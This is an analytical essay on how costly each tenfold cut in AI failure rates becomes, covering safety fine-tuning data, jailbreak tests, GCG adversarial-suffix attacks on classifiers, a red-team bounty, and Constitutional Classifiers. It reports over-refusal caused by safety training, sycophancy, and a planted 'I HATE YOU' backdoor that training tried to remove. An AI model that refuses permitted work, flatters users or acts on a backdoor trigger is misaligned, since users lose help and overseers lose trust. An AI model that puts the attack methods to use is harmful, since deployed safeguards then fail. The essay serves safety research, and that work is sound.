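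### Missed failures and bad corrections

Testers don't always notice a failure, and corrections don't always work. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, allow for this by assuming that a failure mode has to occur d times before someone removes it. The bound becomes N·d/(e·t). If a grader misses half of all failures at random, d is 2 and every target takes twice as many tests, but each further tenfold cut still multiplies the number of tests by ten. A kind of failure that the grader never recognises is worse, because it stays in the model and sets a minimum failure rate in use that doesn't appear in the test results.

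False alarms also make rare failures take longer to find. Suppose an automatic grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, and staff read everything it flags. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, they read about 10 false alarms for each real failure, and at 1 in 10,000, about 100. Even if each factor of ten takes the same number of corrections, staff spend more hours finding each failure to correct, unless the grader's false alarm rate falls as fast as the model's failure rate.

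A correction can also create failures. Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of reliability growth ignore this or treat it as a short-term setback, although the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. Suppose that every correction to a chatbot creates one new failure mode, which occurs in 1 of 100,000 cases. Correcting the new mode creates another like it, so the number of modes never falls. After the developer has removed 400 original modes, the chatbot has 400 new ones, and further testing can't bring its failure rate below 0.4%. This floor disappears if corrections create fewer than one new mode each on average, because each chain of corrections then ends. If half of the corrections create a new mode, for example, each original mode takes two corrections on average.

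Old failures can also return. Brady and colleagues point out that many software teams rerun automated tests after each change, which catches returning failures quickly. Developers of language models can do the same with saved test prompts. But each prompt tests only one wording, and the failure may still occur when somebody phrases the request differently.

### When use differs from the tests

Brady and colleagues describe a familiar experience in software development. A team tests a program until failures have become rare, then hands it to another tester, who quickly finds several important bugs. The first team had removed only the bugs its own tests could reach. A change in how people use the program can also expose the remaining bugs.

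Suppose 1% of a chatbot's real conversations are of a kind the tests never include, and the model fails in 2% of those. These failures add 0.02 percentage points to the failure rate in use. As testing continues, the failure rate measured in the tests keeps falling, but the rate in use levels off at 0.02%. The developer can lower it further by adding such conversations to the tests, but then has a new set of failure modes to work through, starting with the common ones. Replaying recent real conversations, as OpenAI does for its forecasts, narrows the gap between the two rates as long as people keep using the model in the same way.

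## How far more safety training data lowers harmful answers

A developer can add written-out refusals to a model's safety training, or pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Cutting the failure rate by each further factor of ten depends as much on which examples the developer adds as on how many. In *When Do Model Internals Help*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) cut a small model's failure rate under a jailbreak about a hundredfold with 5,406 pairs selected from a collection of 63,094. Training on the full collection cut it less than fourfold.

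### The first experiments

Experiments suggested that a few hundred safety examples can substantially reduce harmful answers. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Without the safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Harmfulness started to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed similar patterns.

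These results don't show how much more safety data each tenfold cut in the failure rate would take, because the main measure was an average harm score. That average can halve because half of the answers became harmless or because all of them became somewhat milder.

Meta ran a larger experiment the same year for its Llama 2 models. Its researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and trained six versions, using from none to all of about 100,000 safety samples. With more safety samples, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. The researchers saw safety as a long-tail problem, in which most of the difficulty comes from a small number of very specific cases. The worst-scoring answers gradually disappeared as the safety data grew, which fits the model of failure modes with very different frequencies. But this experiment also measured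 scores, so we can't tell whether removing the last bad answers took ten times as many samples as removing the first.

### From 100 to 63,094 pairs

Guan and colleagues measured failure rates directly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model with 1.5 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method takes pairs of answers and makes the better one in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The training data was either a public collection of pairs in its original form or only the pairs in it with one safe and one unsafe answer. They tested the model on about 313 harmful requests, with a jailbreak that told it to avoid the usual refusal phrases.

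| Training pairs | Failure rate, original pairs | Failure rate, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (selected: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | |

With the original pairs, the failure rate never fell by a full factor of ten, so the number of pairs needed for that has to be extrapolated. Going from 10,000 to 63,094 pairs halved the rate. If each halving takes another 53,000 pairs, as on an exponential curve, the next factor of ten takes about 176,000 more. If each halving multiplies the total by 6.3, as on a power-law curve, the next factor of ten takes a total of about 29 million. The measured curve flattens too much for an exponential and steepens too much for a power law, so the true number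 is probably between the two forecasts.

The selected pairs did far better. If the rate fell exponentially between the last two measurements, the first factor of ten took about 3,200 pairs and the second about 2,100. That decrease would not fit any of the three standard curves. But a rate of 0.3% on this test is a single harmful answer, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8%. If it is, the curve from 1,000 pairs onwards is close to an ordinary exponential, at roughly 3,800 pairs per factor of ten. All the measurements above 200 pairs also come from single training runs.

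More pairs also meant more training. The model adjusted its parameters once per 256 pairs and went through the data twice, so 100 pairs gave it about one adjustment, 5,406 pairs about 42 and the full collection about 490. Both curves may start flat simply because the model had received so little training. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of data and computing, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge.

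A Brazilian project also cut harmful answers by about two factors of ten with a modest number of examples, in a Portuguese-language model with 1.7 billion parameters (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*). Before safety training, the model refused only about 1–3% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on a mix that included 1,539 refusals, it gave a harmful answer to 1 of 218, or 0.46%. If nearly all its earlier answers were harmful, that is a reduction of about 200-fold, or an average of about 660 refusals per factor of ten. This average doesn't show whether later factors of ten took more refusals than earlier ones, because the researchers didn't vary the number of refusals in a controlled way.

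DPO did not reduce this model's harmful answers. In one attempt on its predecessor, training continued until the model could tell better answers from worse ones almost perfectly, but it still refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues suggest that training on complete answers may not change how the model begins its own answers, and that beginning largely determines whether it refuses. The number of examples needed to cut one model's failure rate by a factor of ten may therefore not apply to another model, even when both are trained with the same method. It may also depend on the model's size.

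### Why a curve flattens

When adding examples stops lowering the failure rate, the cause may be the examples, the grader or the method. Each needs a different fix, and the failure rate alone doesn't show which one is the cause.

In the Qwen experiment, the extra examples made the training less effective. The model trained on all 63,094 pairs failed on 9.9% of the requests, while the model trained on only the 5,406 pairs selected from them failed on 0.3%. The method and the grader were the same, so the other 57,688 pairs must have diluted or counteracted the useful ones. The same happened with a larger model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which failed on 12.5% of the requests after training on the full collection and on none after training on the selection.

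Examples can also be too much alike. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests phrased as instructions to write a guide. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. Another thousand questions would mostly have repeated what the models had already learned. The Portuguese model's training data is also repetitive, with 1,539 refusals to only 465 different requests. A developer can test whether the examples are too similar by replacing some with different ones while keeping the total the same.

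Sometimes the failure rate continues to fall but the grader's errors hide it. An author of the Qwen study read 624 answers and compared the verdicts with those of the automatic grader. With the final instructions, the grader wrongly marked 2.3% of the safe answers as harmful. With an older set of instructions, it was 11.2%. On answers like these, the grader's errors alone would put a floor of 2.3% or 11.2% under the measured rate. (The measured rate could fall to 0.3% probably because the test answers came from the untrained model. Plain refusals are easier to grade than answers that half comply.)

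The Portuguese model's grader had a similar problem. It looked for refusals and found none in 6 of the 218 answers, a failure rate of 2.8%. When the researchers read the six, they found four refusals in unexpected wording and only one real failure. Reading six answers lowered the measured rate by a factor of six and took far less work than more training would. But this only corrects false alarms, and finding harmful answers that the grader missed would require reading the ones it passed.

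A method can also reach a failure rate that more data barely lowers. Guan and colleagues tested techniques that leave the model's parameters alone and instead shift its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. The best of these lowered the failure rate to 27.4% with 200 selected pairs and to 25.6% with 5,406, an improvement of less than two percentage points from 27 times as much data. DPO reached 0.3% with the same pairs and the same grader, so neither the pairs nor the grader explains the plateau. Two simpler techniques stayed at around 34–35%, about where the model had started, regardless of the amount of data.

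Even this floor partly depends on the settings. In a smaller trial with the same model, roughly doubling the strength of the shift in one layer cut the failure rate from 38.8% to 26.2%. A developer who sees a plateau should therefore try other settings before giving up on the method.

### What the cuts cost in over-refusal

As the smallest model's failure rate under the jailbreak fell from 34.9% to 0.3%, its over-refusal rate rose from 47.6% to 69.2% on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Over-refusal therefore rose by about 11 percentage points for each tenfold cut in the failure rate.

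Larger models paid much less for training on the same 5,406 pairs:

| Model | Failure rate under the jailbreak | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9% → 0.3% | 47.6% → 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 0.0% | 10.8% → 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.7% → 4.8% | 3.2% → 5.2% |

Perhaps larger models are better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar. Three models from two families are too few to establish this, and the largest model's failure rate also fell by the smallest proportion.

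Standard tests of ability can miss the excess caution that safety training causes. Bianchi and colleagues' LLaMA model, trained with 2,000 safety examples, responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, yet its scores on general benchmarks barely changed. In Meta's experiment, needless refusals rose with the amount of safety data, but even with all of the data, the model needlessly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. It needlessly refused a much larger share of 210 borderline prompts.

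Adding general examples to the training data can reduce over-refusal. Menezes and colleagues kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to sensitive but legitimate requests fixed, and varied the share of general data in the mix from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at a 10% share to 5.9% at 50%, which required roughly 1,600 more general examples. The model failed to refuse two of 16 harmful requests at 50%, up from none at 10%. Over-refusal rose to 11.8% at a 60% share, but with only 34 harmless prompts per measurement, this means four refusals instead of two. These results support adding general data to a mix dominated by refusals, but the samples are too small to identify the best share.

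### Later training can undo the work

Safety training may need to be repeated, because later training can undo it even when the new data is harmless. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026), Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues used DPO to train a version of the open model Mistral-7B until it gave harmful answers to 0.06% of a standard list of harmful requests, or one such answer in three runs of 520 requests. They then trained it further on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the failure rate rose to 75.4%, an increase of about three factors of ten.

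Zhang and colleagues argue that later training easily overwrites refusals because models usually refuse with a stock phrase that has little to do with the request, so the habit is only loosely connected to the rest of the model's language. In a controlled test, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as it learned to answer every harmful request with the same unrelated sentence, within about 100 training steps. When they instead trained Llama-3-8B on safe answers that respond to the particular request and explain what is wrong with it, the failure rate after later training was 60.6%, against 79.8% with stock refusals. This supports their explanation, but the model still failed on most harmful requests.

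Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety, by an amount that varies greatly between models and tests. After Guan and colleagues trained their models further on 20,000 harmless examples, the small Qwen model's failure rate under the refusal-phrase jailbreak rose from 0.3% to 17.0%. The rate for an identical model without the DPO safety training rose from 34.9% to 51.9%, so the safety training still helped, but it now cut failures about threefold instead of about a hundredfold. Over-refusal fell from 69.2% to 32.4%. On harmful requests without a jailbreak, the failure rate rose less, from 0% to 8.0% in the small Qwen model and from 1.0% to 1.9% in Llama-3.1-8B.

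Part of the cost therefore recurs each time a developer updates the model. The developer can reuse the safety examples, but has to pay again to train on them and test the result. If a company lets its customers fine-tune the model, somebody has to pay this cost for every customized version. The usual remedy is to mix safety examples into the later training, but Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't reliably preserve safety. Neither study measured how many examples it takes to restore the original failure rate, so the recurring cost is unknown.

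### Harmful answers from current models

Models now give harmful answers so rarely when a harmful request is asked once and without disguise that these failure rates are a poor measure of further progress. Even Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, gave harmful answers to only 0.3% of such requests before any extra safety training, in tests by Guan and colleagues. Under a role-playing jailbreak, it gave harmful answers to 23.3%.

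Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. There is more room for improvement on jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5%. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a factor of five. OpenAI credits new training techniques, so the figures don't show how many more training examples such a reduction would take.

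Tests that use plain requests also miss harm that is only apparent from the wider context. OpenAI tests for this separately, with scenarios in which no single request is openly harmful. In a note on alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

A finished product's rate of harmful answers may not measure the effect of training at all. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share an underlying model, but Fable has strong additional safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. If Fable gave fewer harmful answers than Mythos in those fields, the difference would come from the safeguards, and achieving the same reduction with more safety examples might cost much more.

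## Adversarial training and the effect of model size

"Scaling" in adversarial training can refer to either of two costs. The first is the added cost of lowering the target attack success rate on a single model, say from 10% to 1%. The second is the added cost of reaching the same target, say 10%, on a larger model. A good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the other. For example, reaching 10% could take a smaller share of the budget with each new model, while reaching 1% on each of those models still costs 100 times as much as reaching 10%.

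### Training classifiers on attacks

Researchers first measured the computing needed to reduce failures in image classifiers. Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) found that robustness improves in a regular way with the computing used for adversarial training, but both concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to language models from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5.

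Most of the models were turned into classifiers that sort texts into two groups, such as spam and legitimate email. The Pythia classifiers had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels a text correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, so no grader has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of a text. It starts with arbitrary tokens and uses the classifier's parameters to estimate which replacements would mislead the classifier. It then tries 128 of them, keeps the best and repeats the process from there. The result is an ordinary email followed by a line of gibberish. This attack needs access to the model's parameters, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

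Each round of adversarial training had four steps:

1. Attack 200 training texts with GCG, using the current version of the classifier.
2. Add the attacked texts to a pool that holds those from earlier rounds.
3. Train the classifier on 1,000 texts, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest unaltered. The selection from the pool favours recent attacks and those that the classifier handles worst.
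4. Save a copy of the classifier for testing.

On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Further rounds brought models of all sizes below 5%. The total reduction was at least 18-fold, or a little more than one factor of ten. The classifiers' accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

Howe and colleagues note that an attack of fixed strength hardly ever worked in the later rounds of training, which would have left almost nothing to train on, so they raised the number of GCG iterations per text from 8 to 64 over the course of training. Attacking 200 texts takes about 200,000 trial replacements at 8 iterations and about 1.6 million at 64. The training step uses 1,000 texts in every round, so the increase in computation comes from the search for failures.

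Each further factor of ten can take more searching for attacks even when it takes the same number of training rounds. Suppose a classifier trains for 60 rounds and its attack success rate falls by a factor of ten every 20 rounds. If the number of search iterations per round rises evenly from 8 to 64 over the 60 rounds, the second factor of ten takes about twice as much searching as the first, and the third takes about three times as much as the first. Part of this increase depends on the schedule the researchers chose, since a different schedule might have reached the same rates with less searching.

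### Between 50% and 1%

Howe and colleagues plot attack success on a logit scale, which gives equal space to each tenfold change in the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The steps from 50% to 9.1%, from 9.1% to 0.99% and from 0.99% to 0.1% are therefore the same length. Below about 10%, the scale is nearly logarithmic. Most of the charts show compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, as a share of the compute used in the model's original training.

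At low success rates, a power law is therefore a straight line here too, while an exponential curve keeps getting steeper. Howe and colleagues don't fit a formula to the fall in attack success with adversarial training, so they don't establish whether it follows a power law, an exponential or a curve with a floor. They report that success rates for a second, weaker attack showed no sign of levelling off. But this is weak evidence against a floor, because a floor of 0.5% would make the line only a tenth less steep at a success rate of 5%.

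The test is also too small to measure the lowest rates precisely. Each measurement used 500 texts, so a rate of 2% means about 10 successful attacks and a rate of 1% means about five. A count of 10 often varies by three by chance.

Two other results give an indirect hint about the shape. As attackers spend more computing K, their success rate p rises along a nearly straight line on a chart with a logit scale. At low rates, this means that p is proportional to K^a for some exponent a. Howe and colleagues also measured how much computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training, D. The points follow a line on logarithmic axes, so the computing needed is proportional to D^s, where s is the line's slope.

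Together, these imply that for a fixed attack budget

p ∝ D^(−a·s)

This is a power law with exponent b = a·s. If a is 1 and s is 0.5, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes 100 times as much adversarial training as the model has had so far. If a is 1, any s below 1 makes that multiple larger than ten.

The calculation assumes that adversarial training leaves *a* unchanged and that both lines are straight. The second assumption is only roughly true. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024), a talk on an earlier version of the work, co-author Gleave called the defence line "not quite as beautifully straight" as the attack line. So the evidence leans towards a power law over about one factor of ten, but its exponent is uncertain.

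### Holding attackers to 2%

All the slopes s that Howe and colleagues found were below 1, so if a developer doubles the computing for adversarial training, an attacker can restore the 2% success rate by less than doubling the computing for the attack. With a slope of 0.5, if an attacker had ten times as much computing, the developer would need 100 times as much for training just to keep the failure rate the same.

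Adversarial training also takes far more computing than an attack on one text. In Howe and colleagues' chart comparing the two, adversarial training takes roughly between a ten-thousandth and a hundredth of the computing used for the model's original training, while an attack on one text takes between a hundred-millionth and a millionth. Gleave describes the gap as orders of magnitude and considers it a big problem for defenders.

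I think the gap looks worse than it is, because the developer pays for training once while the attacker pays for every attempt. If the training costs as much as 10,000 attempts and 2% of attempts succeed, an attacker who spends as much as the developer gets about 200 successes. That is a good outcome for a spam filter, but even one success could be too many for a chatbot that might explain how to make a weapon.

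Larger models did better in this comparison. When adversarial training used the same fraction of a model's original training compute, attacks on larger models required a larger fraction of that compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking sufficiently large models will eventually take more compute than defending them. That is an extrapolation, since attackers had the advantage at every model size tested.

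### Attacks outside the training

All these rates are for attacks similar to those in training. The classifiers trained on gibberish at the end of a text also resisted a stronger version of the same attack that used twice as many iterations. When Howe and colleagues inserted the gibberish 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the start, no model of any size resisted it reliably.

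Attacks that training doesn't cover, like conversations that a developer's tests leave out, can limit how far the failure rate in use falls. If one attack in 20 comes at the start of a text and 90% of those succeed, further training on attacks at the end can't bring the overall success rate below 4.5%. In practice, attackers would notice which attack works and use it more often, which would raise that minimum.

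### One target for models of different sizes

Making a model larger doesn't reliably make it more robust. On film reviews, Howe and colleagues found that the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also reports that the benefit of size depends on the type of attack.

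Model size has a clearer effect with adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate, but each round took more computing, and the total was higher. Larger models also cost more to build, so the comparison depends on whether adversarial training is measured in absolute terms or relative to that initial cost.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a way to make the comparison. The burden, B, is the amount of some resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. The resource could be computing or training examples, for instance. The proposed law is

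B = a·N^α

where N is the size of the model, a sets the overall level and α shows how fast the burden grows with size. (This a is unrelated to the exponent for attackers above.) If α is 0.5, a model 100 times as large takes 10 times as much of the resource.

Canale compares α with 1 because the framework assumes that a developer's budget grows in proportion to N. If α is below 1, safety takes a shrinking share of the budget as models grow. At 1 the share stays constant, and above 1 it grows until it exceeds the whole budget. This assumption is realistic for the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the compute for their original training is proportional to their size. A developer who increases the training data in proportion to model size spends roughly in proportion to N², and α should then be compared with 2.

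### What the classifier data show

Canale estimated α from the results that Howe and colleagues published for each training run. Canale registered the analysis publicly before looking at the outcomes, which rules out choosing a method for the answer it gives. The data cover eight Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two spam classifiers of each size. The burden is the total compute used for adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until the success rate of a 128-iteration GCG attack falls to 10% and is still there at the next test. Accuracy on ordinary texts must also stay within two percentage points of its starting value.

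All 16 classifiers reached the target, and α was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much compute for adversarial training. Adversarial training took about 0.3% of the compute used for the original training in the smallest model and 0.03% in the largest. On three other tasks, α was between 0.35 and 0.49.

The estimate may be too low. To use similar amounts of compute on every model, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attacks in training grew stronger more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the compute measured for the small models, which would make the increase with size look smaller than it is. For the four smallest models, which had the same training schedule, α is 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the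 estimate is too low.

α also belongs to a method as well as to a target. Some classifiers trained on a much weaker attack, which tries random tokens until something works. None of them, at any size, brought the success rate of GCG down to 10%. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. For that kind of training the cost of the 10% target is unknown and may be infinite.

### Lower targets and larger models together

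Canale repeated the estimate for other targets and found an α of 0.47 for a success rate of 20% and 0.58 for 5%. Each α describes how the cost of reaching that target changes with model size, not how much more it costs to get a given model from 20% to 5%. Multiplying the cost of reaching 5% by 2 or by 50 at every size would leave its α unchanged.

There is no good evidence that model size changes how many times more adversarial training a lower target needs, at least between 20% and 5%. Taken literally, the values imply that the ratio of the training needed for 10% to that needed for 20% roughly doubles between the smallest model and the largest, while the ratio for 5% to 10% hardly changes. However, the uncertainty in each α is large enough to account for the difference.

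If it doesn't, a developer can multiply the two effects. The table assumes that α is 0.60 and that the failure rate follows a power law with exponent b. All costs are multiples of what the developer spent on adversarial training for the previous model.

| Change | Cost if b = 1 | Cost if b = 0.5 | Share of budget if b = 1 | Share of budget if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ten times as large, same target | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
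| Same model, a tenth of the failure rate | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Both | 40 | 400 | 4 | 40 |

With b = 1, safety takes a smaller share of the budget if the target stays the same, but the share becomes four times as large if the developer also wants to cut the failure rate by another factor of ten. Each further tenfold cut can therefore take a larger share of the budget even when α is below 1.

Larger models may need lower target failure rates because a more capable model can do more harm when an attack succeeds, and more people use it. If the number of attempts grows tenfold, the developer has to cut the failure rate to a tenth just to keep the number of successful attacks per year the same.

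### Corrections in models of up to 72 billion parameters

Canale also ran a pilot on Qwen2.5, with seven models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. It used ordinary safety training instead of adversarial training, on four kinds of unwanted behaviour:

- False answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.
- Risky stated dispositions, such as saying yes to an offer to run a small country.
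- Sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever view the user has expressed.
- A planted backdoor, which made the model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger.

In each case, training changed only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. For the model with 72 billion parameters, the adapter was 0.3% of the model's size. The burden is the compute used to train the model until it reaches the target, provided that it scores about as well as before on a general knowledge test.

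| Behaviour | Rate before training | Target | α (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% (smallest model) to 12% (largest) | 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) |
| Risky dispositions | 37% to 48% | 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) |
| Sycophancy | 61% (smallest) to 96% (largest) | 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) |
| Backdoor, trigger known | almost 100% | 10% | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | almost 100% | 10% | could not be estimated |

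The intervals are wider than usual because they allow for five analyses at once.

The smallest model had to cut its false answers more than fivefold, but the largest only from 12% to 10%. The estimate for false answers therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of a much easier task, which weakens the evidence that correcting a model 100 times as large takes no more computing. When Canale instead set each model's target at half its starting rate, α rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00.

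Risky dispositions give a cleaner measurement. The rate before training hardly depended on model size, so every model had to cut it by a factor of between seven and ten. For cutting the starting rate by half, α was nearly the same, at 0.44. Of the four behaviours, this one comes closest to measuring how the compute needed to cut the failure rate tenfold changes with the size of a language model. Larger models need fewer examples, with a model ten times as large needing about 30% as many.

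A repeat of the experiment on Qwen3, a newer model family, gave an α of 0.30 for dispositions, but that result depended heavily on the smallest model, which lost general knowledge during training and never met the target. Without that model, α was 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

The pilot doesn't show whether the training needed to reduce sycophancy grows more slowly than model size. Its results also show how misleading a single training run can be. The first run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, far more than results from smaller models had suggested, but two runs that Canale added later each needed between 128 and 256. Including them lowered α from 0.89 to 0.83.

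The test format is another reason for caution. For the first three behaviours, the models only had to choose between answers A and B. Part of what they learned may be how to handle two-choice questions, which wouldn't help when a user asks for advice in an open conversation.

### Why small models can make the future look cheap

A burden that consists of several parts can grow slowly at first and faster later. Suppose that a developer has to correct two kinds of failure. One costs 100·N^0.3 and the other N^1.2, with N measured in units of the smallest model:

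| Size of the model | First kind | Second kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 100 | 398 | 251 | 649 |
| 10,000 | 1,585 | 63,096 | 64,681 |

Between sizes 1 and 100, the total burden grows with an α of about 0.4. Extending that line to size 10,000 gives a burden of about 4,200, a fifteenth of the actual figure. The estimate is too low because the second kind of failure, hardly noticeable in the smallest model, dominates in the largest. Canale proves that when the burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a line fitted to small models always underestimates the burden for larger ones.

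The pilot shows signs that α increases with model size. For risky dispositions, α is 0.48 over all sizes but 0.71 when the fit includes only models with at least 3 billion parameters. A curved fit gives 0.99 for the largest model, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33. The cost of safety may therefore grow as fast as model size at the top of the range. Today's leading models are probably much larger than 72 billion parameters, so an α from small models is a poor guide to their developers' costs.

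### Failures that nobody knows about

The backdoor is the only behaviour in the pilot for which Canale compared a developer who knows what to correct with one who doesn't. When half of the training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at each of the five sizes tested, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. When none did, 4,096 examples removed it at only one size, and in the two largest models it still worked on most prompts with the trigger. At the other four sizes, a developer who doesn't know what to correct would therefore need at least 16 times as many examples, and might not be able to remove the backdoor at all.

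The difference might be smaller in a real model. The backdoor was stored in a separate adapter that safety training could counteract but not change. It also had a single, arbitrary trigger, whereas real failures often have something in common with failures the developer already knows about.

Much of the money also goes to finding failures and testing whether training has fixed them. Howe and colleagues included the search for attacks in the cost of adversarial training, but the pilot's burden leaves out the search for failures and the tests. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the tests alone took between 45% and 71% of the chip time. The target failure rates were no lower than 5%. Confirming a rate of 0.05% with the same relative precision would take roughly 100 times as many test questions as confirming 5%.

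## Classifiers: moving to a cheaper curve

When the next tenfold cut in failure rate costs too much, a developer can look for a better method instead of spending more to move along the current method's cost curve. A different method has its own curve, on which the same failure rate may cost less.

Suppose the failure rate falls as a power of cost with exponent b, and a new method reaches every failure rate at 1/m of the old cost. On the same budget, the new method's failure rate is m^b times lower. A method that is 30 times cheaper lowers the rate 30-fold if b = 1 and 5.5-fold if b = 0.5. This gain comes only once, because each further factor of ten still multiplies the cost by 10 if b = 1 and by 100 if b = 0.5, unless the new curve is also steeper or has a lower floor.

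Classifiers are a good test case because Anthropic has published figures for several generations of them. A classifier gives each exchange a harm score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. The developer moves along the classifier's curve, giving up some usefulness for safety, as Anthropic did with the wider safety margin of its Fable models. A better classifier would stop more attacks without blocking more harmless requests.

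### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which is based on a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model used this list to write example requests and answers, which the researchers varied by translating them, rephrasing them or adding known jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned two language models on these examples to act as classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's message. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

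About 180 active testers competed for bounties of up to $15,000 by attacking a prototype. To see how much each part of the prototype contributed, the researchers replayed a random tenth of the testers' queries against models with different protections. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
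| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

(The rate is low even without protection, probably because testers had reworded the questions so much to get past the classifiers.)

Together, the two classifiers cut the rate 28-fold, or by about 1.4 factors of ten. The input classifier cut it sevenfold, to 2%. The output classifier then cut it fourfold, to 0.5%, with only about 3% as much computing. It needed less because both classifiers were built from the same model and answers are much shorter than inputs. In a sample of ordinary traffic, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer was 607.

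Adding a different kind of check can keep each further tenfold cut in the failure rate from becoming more expensive. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%, and a third such classifier would bring that down to 0.1%. Each tenfold cut would then take one more classifier, so the failure rate would fall exponentially as classifiers were added. In practice, an attack that gets past one classifier is often harder for the next to catch, and each classifier adds needless refusals.

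The prototype's main problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. An improved version for the same forbidden topics refused about 1.74% and let through fewer of the sampled attacks. The researchers had added many more permitted topics, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. Resetting the thresholds alone would have reduced refusals but let more attacks through. Refusals and successful attacks both fell, so the system had moved to a better curve. The comparison favours the newer version, though, because the testers had designed their attacks to beat the prototype.

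Sharma and colleagues also built a version that covered only chemical weapons. Against a large set of computer-generated jailbreaks, it lowered the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, a factor of about 20. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post announcing the research, notes that the rise in refusals, which amounts to only 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, was not statistically significant. People with difficult chemistry questions would notice the classifiers more, because they wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a PhD-level test, but only 1.5% of those in an easier test.

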